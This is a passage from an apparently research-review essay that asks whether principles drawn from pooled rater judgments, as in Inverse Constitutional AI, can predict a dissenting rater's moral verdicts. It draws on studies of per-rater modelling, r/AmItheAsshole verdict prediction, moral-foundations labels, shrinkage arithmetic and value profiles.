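A minority principle on the final list has no effect if the executor doesn't apply it. Findeis and colleagues' pooled run on 65 held-out comparisons, described earlier, gives some evidence about whether it does. The majority labels came from AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers also made a version with every label reversed, so that the answer most people rejected counted as preferred. They repeated each experiment six times with different random splits. The default judge was the same language model, prompted to pick the better answer without any principles.

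| Judge (GPT-4o) | Agreement with majority labels | Agreement with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Default, no principles | 73% | 27% |
| With extracted principles | 68% | 66% |
| Default with its answers reversed | 28% | 72% |

The principles did not improve agreement with the majority labels, because GPT-4o already chose much as the majority did. They raised agreement with the flipped labels from 27% to 66%. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, agreement was 61%, compared with 34% for the default judge. So GPT-4o could follow written principles that contradicted its default choices, at least for chat preferences.

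The ability to follow unpopular principles varied a lot between models. When given the principles that GPT-4o had extracted, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, reached only 39% on the flipped labels in the smaller run, which is worse than guessing. With one list of principles, GPT-4o reached 70% and two Claude 3 models reached 59–60%. These models are all old now, and newer ones may follow unpopular principles more reliably.

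Flipped labels represent real dissenters poorly, however. A rater who gave the flipped answers would disagree with the majority on every case, whereas Joan agrees with it on 60%. Some of the principles extracted from the flipped labels were preferences for answers that had "incorrect or nonsensical logic" or ended abruptly. Hardly anyone sincerely holds such preferences. They describe bad answers, as one would expect from reversing the choices of people who were looking for good ones.

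The flipped task is also much easier than predicting Joan. As the table shows, reversing the default judge's every answer works better than using the extracted principles. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few opposed principles may be enough to put the model into an "opposite persona" that inverts its choices even where no principle applies. Such a persona would be wrong about Joan on the twelve cases in twenty where she sides with the majority, so a list that predicts her has to specify where the executor should depart from the common view.

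The experiment also did not test how the filter treats minority views. The researchers had reversed all the labels, so the unpopular principles matched most of the data and received positive scores. A closer test would mix a minority of consistent dissenting verdicts into a larger pool and check whether the filter kept the principle behind them.

### How the executor treats conflicting principles

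Clifford and colleagues separate three jobs that a single language model often does. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator (a model, not a human rater) works out what each one implies for each case, and an executor combines the implications into a verdict. Each job gives the model some influence over what a principle means in practice.

Whether a principle predicts a verdict can depend on which model annotates it. When different models agreed that a principle was relevant, they disagreed about which answer it favoured in more than a quarter of cases. Some of that disagreement is noise, since two runs of the same model agreed only 80.5% of the time. But suppose one model classifies staying silent about savings as "hiding money" and another does not. Joan's rule will correctly predict her verdict on the millionaire with the first annotator, and will be irrelevant to it with the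 second.

The majority-vote executor described earlier counts the votes of principles rather than raters, but a minority view can still be outvoted. Suppose the list contains Joan's rule, "people may keep their savings private" and "couples who live apart owe each other no financial disclosure". All three apply to the millionaire, and Joan's rule loses by two to one. Clifford and colleagues also tried a priority vote, which follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate on the training data. On pooled data, a principle that most raters reject will seldom be the most accurate.

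They also tried to improve the principles themselves with a refined procedure that drops weak candidates early and asks the language model to rewrite mediocre ones after seeing examples where they succeeded and failed. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, although the margins of error, about four points on each figure, overlap. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, almost level with the language model's 65.5%. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions with "unless" or "except when", so the executor has less to fill in.

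The refined procedure adds exceptions to principles and accepts narrower ones, with a minimum relevance of 2–4% instead of 10%. But the exceptions are likely to be the majority's rather than the qualifications that clustering removes, because the procedure takes its successes and failures from the pooled labels. In most of the runs, it dropped principles with accuracy below 55% and rewrote those between 55% and 65%. Joan's rule would be 20% accurate if the others opposed it, so the procedure would drop it. If the others judged at random, the rule would be 60% accurate, and the model would rewrite it to fit their verdicts better.

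### The executor's own moral leanings

Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model can use its own background preferences to settle conflicts between principles. Whether this hurts dissenters depends on how close those preferences are to the majority's.

The best evidence on moral verdicts comes from Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected posts and replies from r/AmItheAsshole and had a language model retell each post in neutral terms, so that the models under study would be less likely to recognise it from their training data. They kept the 7.2% of posts that the model never identified as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, each with a written reason. Commenters could read earlier replies, so these verdicts were not independent.

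Russo and colleagues then asked ten language models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with people's. The average gap was about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a panel of different models. The gap was small on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel on the most divided ones. On those dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

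Part of this increase is arithmetic. A model that always returned the majority verdict would miss by 5 points on a dilemma that split 95 to 5, and by 45 points on one that split 55 to 45. The widening gap could arise simply because the model picks one side and repeats its verdict, so it doesn't show that models understand difficult dilemmas less well. But a model that does this is still a poor executor for people on the other side.

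The written reasons suggest how such a model might treat Joan. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 categories. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and honesty for 4.7%, compared with 5.5% and 3.5% of people's. In the millionaire's case, autonomy supports keeping the savings private and honesty supports disclosing them. If an executor weighs values roughly as often as it mentions them, it will tend to resolve that conflict against Joan, even with her rule on the list. That assumption is very uncertain, since the reasons a model gives may not be what determined its verdict.

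Executors are also likely to lean towards the majority, since developers commonly train language models on human preferences, and GPT-4o's default choices matched the majority labels on AlpacaEval 73% of the time. When a list of principles is vague or doesn't cover some point, the executor will probably default to a common view. This helps pooled principles predict majority raters, regardless of how the principles are worded, but it produces wrong predictions for a dissenter in the cases where she disagrees with the majority.

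Instructions can partly counteract the leaning. Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values that people had mentioned on similar topics and told the models to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and the gap on the most divided dilemmas fell from 31 to 5. They estimated how common the values were from all the human reasons in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas being tested, so the improvement might be smaller on new dilemmas.

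A model can also match the overall split without being able to predict individual verdicts. A model that answers "at fault" at random 20% of the time reproduces an eight-to-two split. But it predicts Joan's dissenting verdict correctly only 20% of the time, because it has no information about who dissents.

### Do stated reasons preserve more minority views?

A rater's choice between two answers is compatible with many principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, about a "flurk" in a "glooben". Two candidate answers both politely ask for clarification, and the rater preferred the longer one. A model that saw only this choice might infer a principle favouring detail, but the rater explained in writing that the shorter answer sounded snarky and dismissive.

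Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, has a language model turn such explanations into candidate principles. For moral verdicts, this could help with several of the problems above. Joan would state her actual rule, possibly with its exceptions. Maria's explanation would show that she thought the writer had hidden debts, so a researcher could set her verdict aside as a mistake. The method also replaces k-means with hierarchical clustering, which merges principles only if they are similar enough, instead of forcing unrelated ones together to reach a fixed number of clusters. But a model then summarises the five principles nearest the middle of each cluster, so an unusual qualification can still disappear.

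The scoring still uses the pooled labels. A principle's score is the number of choices it predicts correctly, divided by the number of choices it is relevant to plus nine. The added nine penalises principles with very little data. Joan's rule would score 60/309, or 19%, and its opposite 240/309, or 78%. The principle drawn from her explanation fails for the same reason as before, however well the explanation is worded.

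This method is better at keeping narrow principles than the original ranking by correct minus incorrect predictions, provided that most raters who face the relevant cases agree with them. A narrow rule that is right about 45 of 50 relevant choices scores 76%, while a broad rule that is right about 577 of 1,000 scores 57%. Under the original ranking, the broad rule would score 154 and the narrow one 40.

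Bell and colleagues take a second set of principles from general statements that PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave. They group these statements using proportionally fair clustering, which aims to keep different groups' values represented, with each cluster standing for at least three statements. This protects minority views more directly than anything in the original algorithm. However, they then rank the clusters by how closely the statements in each agree, and the final list of ten includes only five of these principles, so a small group's value can have its own cluster and still be left out.

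In a survey of 51 people, 41 personally preferred the resulting constitution to one made by Inverse Constitutional AI. This is weak evidence about dissent, because a constitution that most respondents prefer may still predict the minority poorly. The preference may also have nothing to do with the explanations, since only the new constitution drew on the general statements. The researchers fine-tuned models on both constitutions but did not test how well either list predicted dissenting raters.

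Stated reasons therefore make minority principles more likely to appear among the candidates, but there is little reason to expect more of them on the final list if the scoring stays the same. One remedy would be to score each principle on held-out verdicts from the raters whose explanations produced it. The Reddit replies that Russo and colleagues collected contain both verdicts and reasons, so researchers could try this on moral judgments from anyone who replied to enough dilemmas.

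## Is moral dissent regular enough to be predicted?

A principle can predict a rater's dissenting verdicts only if they follow some pattern. On the noise view they follow none, because every case has one correct verdict and each rater departs from it by accident with some fixed probability *e*, whatever the case is about. Her past verdicts show how often she errs, but not which case she will get wrong next. As long as *e* is below one half, the best prediction for every rater is the correct verdict, so principles drawn from Joan's own verdicts could never predict her verdicts better than a pooled list that always gave the correct one.

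The noise view is the usual justification for majority voting, because independent errors tend to cancel out. It also underlies Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates the correct answers and each rater's error rate together. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) applies similar reasoning to moral judgments by language models, and argues against plain averaging because a single outlier can distort the consensus. Guarding against outliers makes sense if the outlier answers at random, but it could also reduce Joan's influence.

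Some disagreement about moral material is clearly noise. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators decided whether each of 150 passages contained moralising speech. Three had worked on the project for more than a year and two for a few months. Agreement was highest among the three experienced annotators, so unfamiliarity with the task probably explains part of the disagreement.

The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, however, gives strong evidence that noise does not explain all dissent. On the three comparisons that divided participants, the more popular patient received about 63% of the answers. If everyone had preferred that patient and the other 37% of answers were accidents, each participant would have matched her own more frequent answer about 67% of the time over ten sessions. The actual figure was 86–88%. If everyone gave accidental answers equally often, roughly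 three-quarters of the answers for the less popular patient came from people who usually chose that patient.

But a rater can repeat an answer without following a rule. Joan might blame the millionaire every time she is asked and still have no principle that carries over to other cases. The harder question is whether a rater's past verdicts help predict her verdict on a case she has never seen.

### The perspectivist reply

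Perspectivists hold that raters often dissent for consistent reasons, and that merging their labels destroys the evidence of this. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority voting can even create inconsistency. Suppose two groups of raters each label a different post, and both posts contain the same phrase. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second don't, the posts get opposite labels, although every rater may have applied her own standard consistently. A model trained on the majority labels then has to learn from this contradiction.

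*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gives slight evidence that carelessness isn't the main source of moral disagreement. Three raters read the same 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92), but much less about which decision was right (kappa about 0.32 to 0.36). Careless raters would have disagreed about both. Still, the moral question may have been harder, and three people are too few to show whether the disagreement followed a pattern.

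Perspectivism implies releasing each rater's labels, modeling raters separately and scoring predictions against individual raters' labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommended that dataset builders publish every rater's labels, preferably anonymously. They also asked for demographic information where builders can share it responsibly, and for an account of how builders recruited raters and assigned their work. Publishing only the split on each item would show that two people in ten blamed the millionaire, but not whether the same two people also dissent together on other items.

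Their evidence was that majority labels represent some raters much better than others. They examined labels of positive and negative sentiment as well as the emotion labels discussed earlier. For sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. Those raters supplied only about 40 labels each on average, so chance probably explains part of the spread. White raters agreed with the majority label slightly more than Black raters did (0.42 against 0.37), but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, so race is a poor predictor of how often a particular rater dissents. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. As with the emotion labels, a low kappa doesn't show whether a rater's dissent was regular.

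Five years later, majority voting is still standard practice. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from seven major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They criticise what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy of treating raters as faulty instruments and correcting their readings mathematically. Papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tended to treat disagreement as something to clean up, whereas proposals for preserving it came more often from sociology and the humanities. Many AI teams also resisted using diverse raters for fear that subjectivity would make their results harder to reproduce.

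The review makes a good case that voting often discards real differences of view, but it goes too far in calling disagreement a "high-fidelity signal", given how often people contradict themselves. It synthesizes themes and doesn't estimate what share of disagreement is systematic. One of its findings also suggests that poorly paid workers tend to give safe answers or guess what the client wants. If so, the labels contain less dissent than the raters' views, and keeping every label separate won't recover the missing dissent.

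Even researchers who reject the idea of a single moral truth often keep the majority label for convenience. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares ethical judgments by people and language models, with three human raters for each item. It describes the majority label as a practical point of comparison, not moral ground truth, but the relevant scores exclude items without a usable majority, which are the ones that divided the raters most.

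### One shared encoder and an output for each rater

It is difficult to model raters separately when each has labelled only part of the data. Davani and colleagues dealt with this by sharing most of the model between them:

1. BERT, an early language model, reads a text and turns it into a list of 768 numbers. This part is the encoder.
2. Each rater has her own small output layer, which converts the same 768 numbers into a prediction of her label.
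3. During training, the program compares predictions with the labels of the raters who actually labelled the text. It adds up the errors and uses the total to adjust both those raters' output layers and the encoder.

The encoder therefore learns from everyone's labels, while each output layer learns from one person's. If Joan were a rater, other raters' labels on thousands of texts she had never seen would help predict her label.

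Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had labelled for hate speech. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of posts flagged as hateful that really have that label) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model trained on majority labels scored 57.3 at predicting the majority label. A shared encoder with a separate output for each rater scored 59.5 when the researchers took a majority vote of its outputs, so training on raters separately did not make it worse at predicting the majority. The shared encoder also scored higher on two of six emotion labels with all 82 raters, and on four with only the 53 raters who had supplied over 1,000 labels. Most of these differences on the emotion labels were within the variation between runs.

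The design scored 63.2 at predicting individual labels. Davani and colleagues didn't report how well the ordinary model's single answer matched those same labels, so this score is weaker evidence of regular dissent than it seems. Their design also estimated the amount of disagreement about a post better than standard methods did, but a model trained to predict that amount directly from the text did about equally well. One can often tell that a post will divide people without being able to predict who will take which side.

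They also tried giving each rater a separate model, which scored only 53.5 on the majority label, although the raters had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. An extractor that sees only Joan's verdicts also can't learn from anyone else's. But a modern language model has already learned a lot about how people judge conflicts, so it may need far fewer examples than those models to identify what is unusual about her.

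### Predicting the people a statement targets

Some dissenting ratings matter because of who gives them. If a comment insults deaf people, deaf raters are probably better placed than others to judge how offensive it is, but a panel of five may include one deaf person or none. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a system for predicting how members of the targeted group would rate a comment. One model predicts which group the comment targets. Another takes a short description of a rater, followed by the comment, and predicts her rating from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The description covers her demographics and her answers to a survey about online content, such as whether she thinks toxic comments are a problem.

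The right baseline is a model given only the text, which predicts the same rating for everyone. Its average error on individual ratings was 0.88 points. Adding demographics and survey answers reduced the error by 22%, to 0.69. For members of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error on their average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. On comments that the targeted group found at least somewhat offensive, the error fell by a similar amount, from 0.96 to 0.80.

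The system could have memorised individual raters, because fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one rater. But Fleisig and colleagues also trained a version with only three facts about each rater (race, opinion on toxic comments and the kinds of social media she used). On average, about 31 raters shared each combination, and the error was still only 0.79. This suggests that part of what distinguishes one rater from another is common to people like her.

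Giving the model an arbitrary ID for each rater made it slightly worse, with an error of 0.92. Raters may still differ in ways that their demographics and opinions don't capture. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model couldn't make good use of IDs, and they cite an earlier system, jury learning, that reached an error of 0.61 on the same data with IDs and demographics.

These were ratings of offensiveness, not moral verdicts, and some of the gain may come from how people use the scale. A person who considers toxic comments a serious problem will probably give most comments higher ratings. A model can use that tendency to predict her ratings without learning which comments she finds worse than other people do.

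### Individual verdicts on social conflicts

The most direct evidence on moral verdicts comes from r/AmItheAsshole. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) collected verdicts on about 21,000 posts and kept only commenters who had given more than five verdicts. That left 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people, and about 71% of the verdicts were "not at fault". The commenters chose which posts to answer and, as in other Reddit data, their verdicts weren't independent.

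The researchers divided the verdicts into training and test data in several ways. In a random split, the same cases and people can appear in both sets. In a split by author, the model predicts the verdicts of people with no verdicts in the training data, but on cases that other people judged there. In a split by case, it predicts verdicts on new cases, often by people whose other verdicts are in the training data. Only the split by case resembles predicting Joan's next verdict from her principles.

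They also varied the information the model received about the rater. Each cell below gives accuracy, then macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "at fault" and "not at fault".

| Information about the rater | Random split | New raters | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary ID | 85.1 / 82.1 | 84.3 / 81.1 | 66.7 / 55.0 |
| Average of her other comments | 86.1 / 83.3 | 86.0 / 83.2 | 66.5 / 56.2 |
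| Random sample of her comments | 83.9 / 80.6 | 70.2 / 41.2 | 69.6 / 52.9 |
| Profile of her writing | 85.5 / 82.4 | 85.2 / 82.3 | 68.4 / 56.1 |
| Network of raters who judged the same posts | 86.0 / 83.0 | 85.6 / 82.7 | 67.8 / 54.4 |
| Always "not at fault" (accuracy only) | 70 | 70 | 71 |

The accuracies of around 86% mostly reflect agreement between raters, so they are weaker evidence that individual verdicts are predictable than they seem. The model with rater IDs correctly predicted 84.3% of new raters' verdicts, even though their IDs were not in the training data and so carried no information about them. It could do this because it was trained on other people's verdicts on the same cases. Using the new raters' own comments raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, to 86.0%.

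On new cases, none of the models was more accurate than always answering "not at fault". The models did slightly better on macro F1, scoring between 53 and 56, compared with about 50 for randomly guessing "not at fault" 71% of the time. Using the rater's comments improved a model's score by at most about one point over what it achieved with her ID.

The raters may have been more predictable than the poor results on new cases suggest. The models were given only the title of each post, which often leaves out what the verdict depends on. They were also built on a small language model from 2019, and current models would probably be much better at predicting how most people will react to a new post. It is less clear how much information about the rater would improve those predictions.

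Accuracy was much higher for some raters than for others, but this is hard to interpret because some raters had as few as ten test verdicts, which gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly higher for raters with more training verdicts, with a correlation of about 0.2.

Plepi and colleagues also found that their models did better on conflicts between people who are close. With the random sample of comments, macro F1 averaged 67.9 on family conflicts and 61.6 on conflicts between strangers or co-workers. They conclude that personal information helps more when the relationship is closer, but they compared these scores with a fixed baseline of 50 and not with a model that ignored the rater. The scores could also differ because people agree more about family conflicts, which would make everyone's verdicts easier to predict.

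### Which comments help?

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study on nearly the same data, found a much better way to use a rater's history. It gave the model only the few comments by the rater that most resembled the new post. In the millionaire example, these might be Joan's comments on a hidden debt and a secret inheritance.

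| Comments by the rater | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| All of them | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| Five at random | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| Five most similar to the post | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| Thirty most similar to the post | 68.8 | 59.2 |

Five similar comments raised macro F1 by 6.6 points over none, and their advantage over five random comments was statistically significant. Adding more comments made the results worse, presumably because the later ones were less relevant. We would expect these results if a rater's verdicts follow rules about particular kinds of conduct. Joan's views on hidden money, but not her views on wedding guests, would then help predict her verdict on the millionaire.

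Facts about the rater's life were less useful than her comments on similar conflicts. Henderson and colleagues sorted comments by what people disclosed in them, such as their age, job, relationships or opinions. Of these categories, comments that revealed demographics did best, with a macro F1 of 58.6. Three-quarters of the most similar comments fell into none of the categories, so their usefulness usually didn't come from explicit facts about the rater that the researchers could detect.

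However, the gain could also have another explanation. Joan often agrees with the majority, so her comments on a secret inheritance also contain information about how people in general judge secret inheritances. Five comments by Maria on similar posts might have helped the model almost as much. The random comments don't rule this out, because they differ from the similar ones in topic as well as in relevance to Joan's views. The experiment needs a version in which the model gets similar comments by a different rater. If Joan's own comments predict her verdicts better than the other rater's do, the difference is evidence of a personal rule.

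The practical gain is also modest. About 70% of the verdicts in the data were "not at fault", so an accuracy of 71.4% is barely higher than the accuracy of always predicting that verdict.

### Raters who label moral values in tweets

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports much larger gains on moral material. The study used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had labelled according to moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each of the five, a rater marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither. Most tweets had three or four raters, who often disagreed.

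The design resembles that of Davani and colleagues, with a shared BERT encoder and separate parameters for each rater. Ren and colleagues compared three models. The first ignores the rater and computes a score *s* for each of the three possible labels from the text alone. The second adds a fixed amount for each rater and label:

score = *s*(text, label) + *b*(rater, label).

This takes only three extra numbers per rater, or 69 in all. The third gives each rater her own weights *w* for 256 features *z* of the text:

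score = *w*(rater, label) · *z*(text) + *b*(rater, label).

The second model can represent a rater who marks "harm" more often than others, but it makes the same adjustment to every tweet. The third can also represent a rater who sees harm in insults but not in harsh policies.

| Foundation | Macro F1 ignoring the rater | Gain from the fixed adjustment | Further gain from own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
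| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +10.2 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +5.7 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +4.9 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Average | 62.6 | +4.2 | +6.0 |

Average macro F1 rose from 62.6 to 66.8 with the fixed adjustment, and to 72.8 when each rater had her own weights. All the test tweets were new to the models, and the first model is the comparison missing from Davani and colleagues' study. The average gain of 10.2 points is good evidence that raters differ in regular ways, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that disagreement is random error around one correct label.

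But 4.2 of the 10.2 points come from the fixed adjustment. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned adjustments with a calculation of how often each rater used each label relative to the other raters, the model did about equally well. They argue that the learned adjustments contain more than label frequencies, because the two sets of numbers differ in size. If so, the extra information made little difference to the predictions.

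The other six points require the model to respond to the content of the tweet, so a general tendency can't explain them. But the way the work was divided might explain some of them. The tweets covered seven topics, and the raters fell into clusters that labelled mostly the same tweets and shared few with other clusters. A rater's weights may therefore partly reflect the topics she worked on. Individuals clearly differ too, because one rater marked the virtue of fairness less often than average while another from the same cluster marked it more often. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use one rater's weights to predict the labels of another rater from the same cluster and see how much accuracy falls.

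When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 raters to predict the aggregated label, the model with individual weights did substantially worse than the model that ignored raters. They attribute this to the clusters, because averaging applies each rater's weights to topics she never labelled. This would be like using principles drawn from Joan's verdicts on secrets between partners to predict her verdict on a parking dispute between neighbours.

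### From regular labels to moral views

The raters in the tweet study identified the moral values a tweet appealed to, not whether anything was right or wrong. Two people can agree that a tweet calling for deserters to be jailed appeals to loyalty but disagree about whether deserters should go to jail, or share the same view of desertion but disagree about whether the tweet is about loyalty or authority. The study shows that people differ consistently in how they interpret moral language, which is relevant to moral judgment but distinct from it.

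Ren and colleagues point out that the gains were larger for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness, and connect this with research finding that care and fairness have wider support across the political spectrum. That would suggest that the model had learned something about the raters' own values. But authority, loyalty and purity were also rarer labels. Raters found purity or its opposite in 9% of cases, and care or harm in 20%. Small differences in how readily people use a rare label can have a large effect on F1. Ren and colleagues had no information about the raters' politics or values, so they couldn't check which explanation was right.

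The distinction between a tendency and a principle also matters for verdicts about conduct. A strict rater, Nora, might blame the writer whenever at least 20% of other raters do. She would dissent often and very predictably. Her strictness may be a sincere moral view, but a single threshold describes it, and a list of principles could add little to the instruction "be stricter than most people".

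The same approach fails for Joan. Since 20% of raters blamed the millionaire, a model with only a fixed adjustment would have to make Joan as strict as Nora to predict Joan's verdict correctly. It would then predict that she blames the writer in every other case where at least a fifth of raters do, including quarrels that have nothing to do with secrets. Many of those predictions would be wrong, because nearly all of Joan's dissent concerns things that people concealed from a partner or relative. A study that claims to have found a personal principle should therefore show that the principle predicts which cases a rater dissents on, not only how often she dissents.

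Dissent that depends on the case can also reflect bias. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) uses 126,716 verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole by 18,111 commenters whose age and gender were known, on posts that stated the writer's age and gender. It reports that intergroup bias helps predict social judgment. If a man excuses men for conduct he condemns in women, his verdicts can be predicted from the content of the post. An extractor might find and record this pattern, but the man would probably deny that it was one of his principles. One way to check for such bias is to show raters the same conflict with the genders reversed.

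Together, the studies make it very likely that dissent is partly regular, but the large gains were in predicting offensiveness ratings and labels of moral language. For moral verdicts about new cases, the best result is Henderson and colleagues' gain of 6.6 points, some of which may have come from general information about similar conflicts. Individual principles are therefore worth testing, but we can't assume they will work.

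### Cases that divide people

Average accuracy is a poor test of whether personal information helps predict dissenting verdicts, because most of the benefit should occur on divided cases, and easy cases can dominate the average. Predicting each person's usual answer instead of the popular one would have raised accuracy by about 24 points on the divisive kidney comparisons, but by almost nothing on the easy ones.

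The main results from Plepi and colleagues and from Henderson and colleagues combine unanimous and divided cases. These results would be more informative if the gain in prediction from a rater's comments were reported separately for cases that split 55 to 45, 75 to 25 and 95 to 5. If the gain were largest on the most divided cases, that would be good evidence that the comments revealed personal views.

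Russo and colleagues break down their results by how divided people were, but they tested whether language models could reproduce the overall split, not whether they could predict individuals. Their analysis of written reasons is more relevant here. They scored how varied the values were in the reasons given for each dilemma, from 0 if every reason mentioned the same value to 1 if all values were equally common. People averaged 0.57 and language models 0.46, and the difference was greatest on the most divided dilemmas, where people drew on a wider range of values. This is some evidence that people who disagree about hard cases are thinking about different things, not just making more mistakes. But it is far from conclusive, because commenters who had read the earlier replies may have looked for something new to say.

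## Do a person's own principles predict her verdicts better than pooled ones?

We have only a few of Joan's own verdicts. The pool contains far more, but most come from people who disagree with her about secrets. Individual principles predict her verdicts better when that disagreement causes more error than the shortage of her own verdicts, and we can estimate roughly when this happens with simple arithmetic.

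### How many judgments are enough?

Suppose raters differ in how much weight they give to some consideration, such as the fact that a person hid something from a partner. Each of Joan's judgments on a relevant case gives a noisy reading of her weight, with variance *s*². If the readings are independent, the average of *n* of them has

error variance = *s*² / *n*.

A large pool measures the average rater's weight almost exactly, but Joan's weight differs from that average by some distance *d*. Using the pool's figure for her gives a squared error of *d*², no matter how many raters join the pool. Her own data therefore have the smaller expected error when

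*s*² / *n* < *d*², or *n* > *s*² / *d*².

If *d* is 0.2*s*, the pool and her own data are equally accurate at 25 judgments, and her own data are more accurate after that. If *d* is 0.5*s*, they are equally accurate at only four. Maria's weight is close to the average, so the pool would stay more accurate for longer than anyone is likely to keep collecting her verdicts.

The same formula works for how often someone assigns blame. Suppose raters on average blame the person who kept the secret in 20% of such cases, and Joan does so in 40%. If each verdict counts as 1 or 0, its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while *d*² is 0.2² = 0.04, so her own record becomes the better guide after six relevant cases. The further her rate is from the average, the fewer cases are needed. If she blamed the secret-keeper 90% of the time, a single case would on average be a better guide than the pool, but if she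 did so 25% of the time, it would take 75 cases.

These figures are optimistic, however. Only dilemmas that involve the consideration are useful, so if one dilemma in ten involves a secret, getting 25 relevant judgments takes about 250 dilemmas. The formula also assumes that someone already knows secrecy sets Joan apart. An extractor has to discover this from the same few verdicts, and many other explanations may fit them equally well.

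### Mixing the two sources

A researcher doesn't have to choose between Joan's data and the pool's. The usual compromise is shrinkage, which pulls her estimate part of the way towards the average:

estimate = *w* × (her own average) + (1 − *w*) × (the pool's average).

If weights vary across raters with variance *t*², the value of *w* that minimises the average error is

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *s*²/*t*²).

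With few judgments, *w* is close to 0 and the estimate is nearly the pool's. It approaches 1 as her record grows. With *t* = 0.2*s* and 25 judgments, *w* is exactly one half. For a rater at distance *d*, the expected squared error is then

(1 − *w*)² *d*² + *w*² *s*²/*n*.

The table gives this error in units of *s*².

| Distance from the average | Pool only | Own data only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
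| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.2*s* (typical) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.5*s* | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Averaged over all raters, the compromise has half the error of either source alone. But the first term of the formula grows with the square of a rater's distance from the average, so most of the remaining error falls on the raters who are furthest out. For the rater at 0.5*s*, the compromise predicts better than the pool alone, but worse than her own principles alone. In this example, that is true of anyone further out than about 0.35*s*, or roughly 8% of raters if weights follow a bell curve. The method with the lowest average error can therefore be the wrong choice for predicting dissenters' verdicts.

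One way round this is to choose *w* separately for each consideration. Suppose five considerations matter, Joan is at 0.5*s* on secrecy and exactly average on the other four, and she has judged 25 cases on each. The errors add up to 0.25 for the pool, 0.20 for her own data and about 0.11 for an even mixture of the two on every consideration. Using her data for secrecy and the pool's for everything else gives 0.04. Written as principles, this would be the pooled list with Joan's principle on secrecy replacing the pool's. Working out which principle to replace is difficult and requires a check on further verdicts.

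Individual principles also undergo some shrinkage that nobody chose, because the executor tends to fill the gaps in Joan's list with common opinion.

### Describing a rater's values in words

The closest thing to a large test of individual principles comes from Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. A value profile is a description in plain language of the values that might explain someone's ratings. The method has two parts:

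1. A language model, the encoder, reads some of a rater's ratings and writes a bulleted list of values or beliefs she may hold. The prompt asks for general beliefs that could apply to other situations, and permits speculation.
2. Another language model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item, and gives a probability for each rating the person might choose.

The researchers trained only the decoder and left the encoder unchanged. They trained the decoder on half the raters and tested it on the other half, and they kept the ratings used to write each profile separate from those used to test it. The decoder therefore had to predict new ratings by people who were not in its training data, and the profile was its only information about each person.

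To compare profiles with other information about a rater, they trained a separate decoder for each kind. One received the rater's demographics, another received examples of her ratings, and another received nothing about her. They then measured each decoder's test loss, which is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the rating that the person actually chose. Their measure of predictive information is

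usable information = loss with no rater information − loss with rater information.

If a decoder with no information gives Joan's actual verdict a probability of 50%, its loss on that verdict is 0.69. If her profile raises the probability to 75%, the loss falls to 0.29, so the profile has supplied about 0.4 units of information. This measure suits dissenting verdicts better than accuracy does. In a yes-or-no case, a profile that raises the probability of a dissenting verdict from 10% to 40% provides a lot of information about the rater but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the decoder still favors the other verdict.

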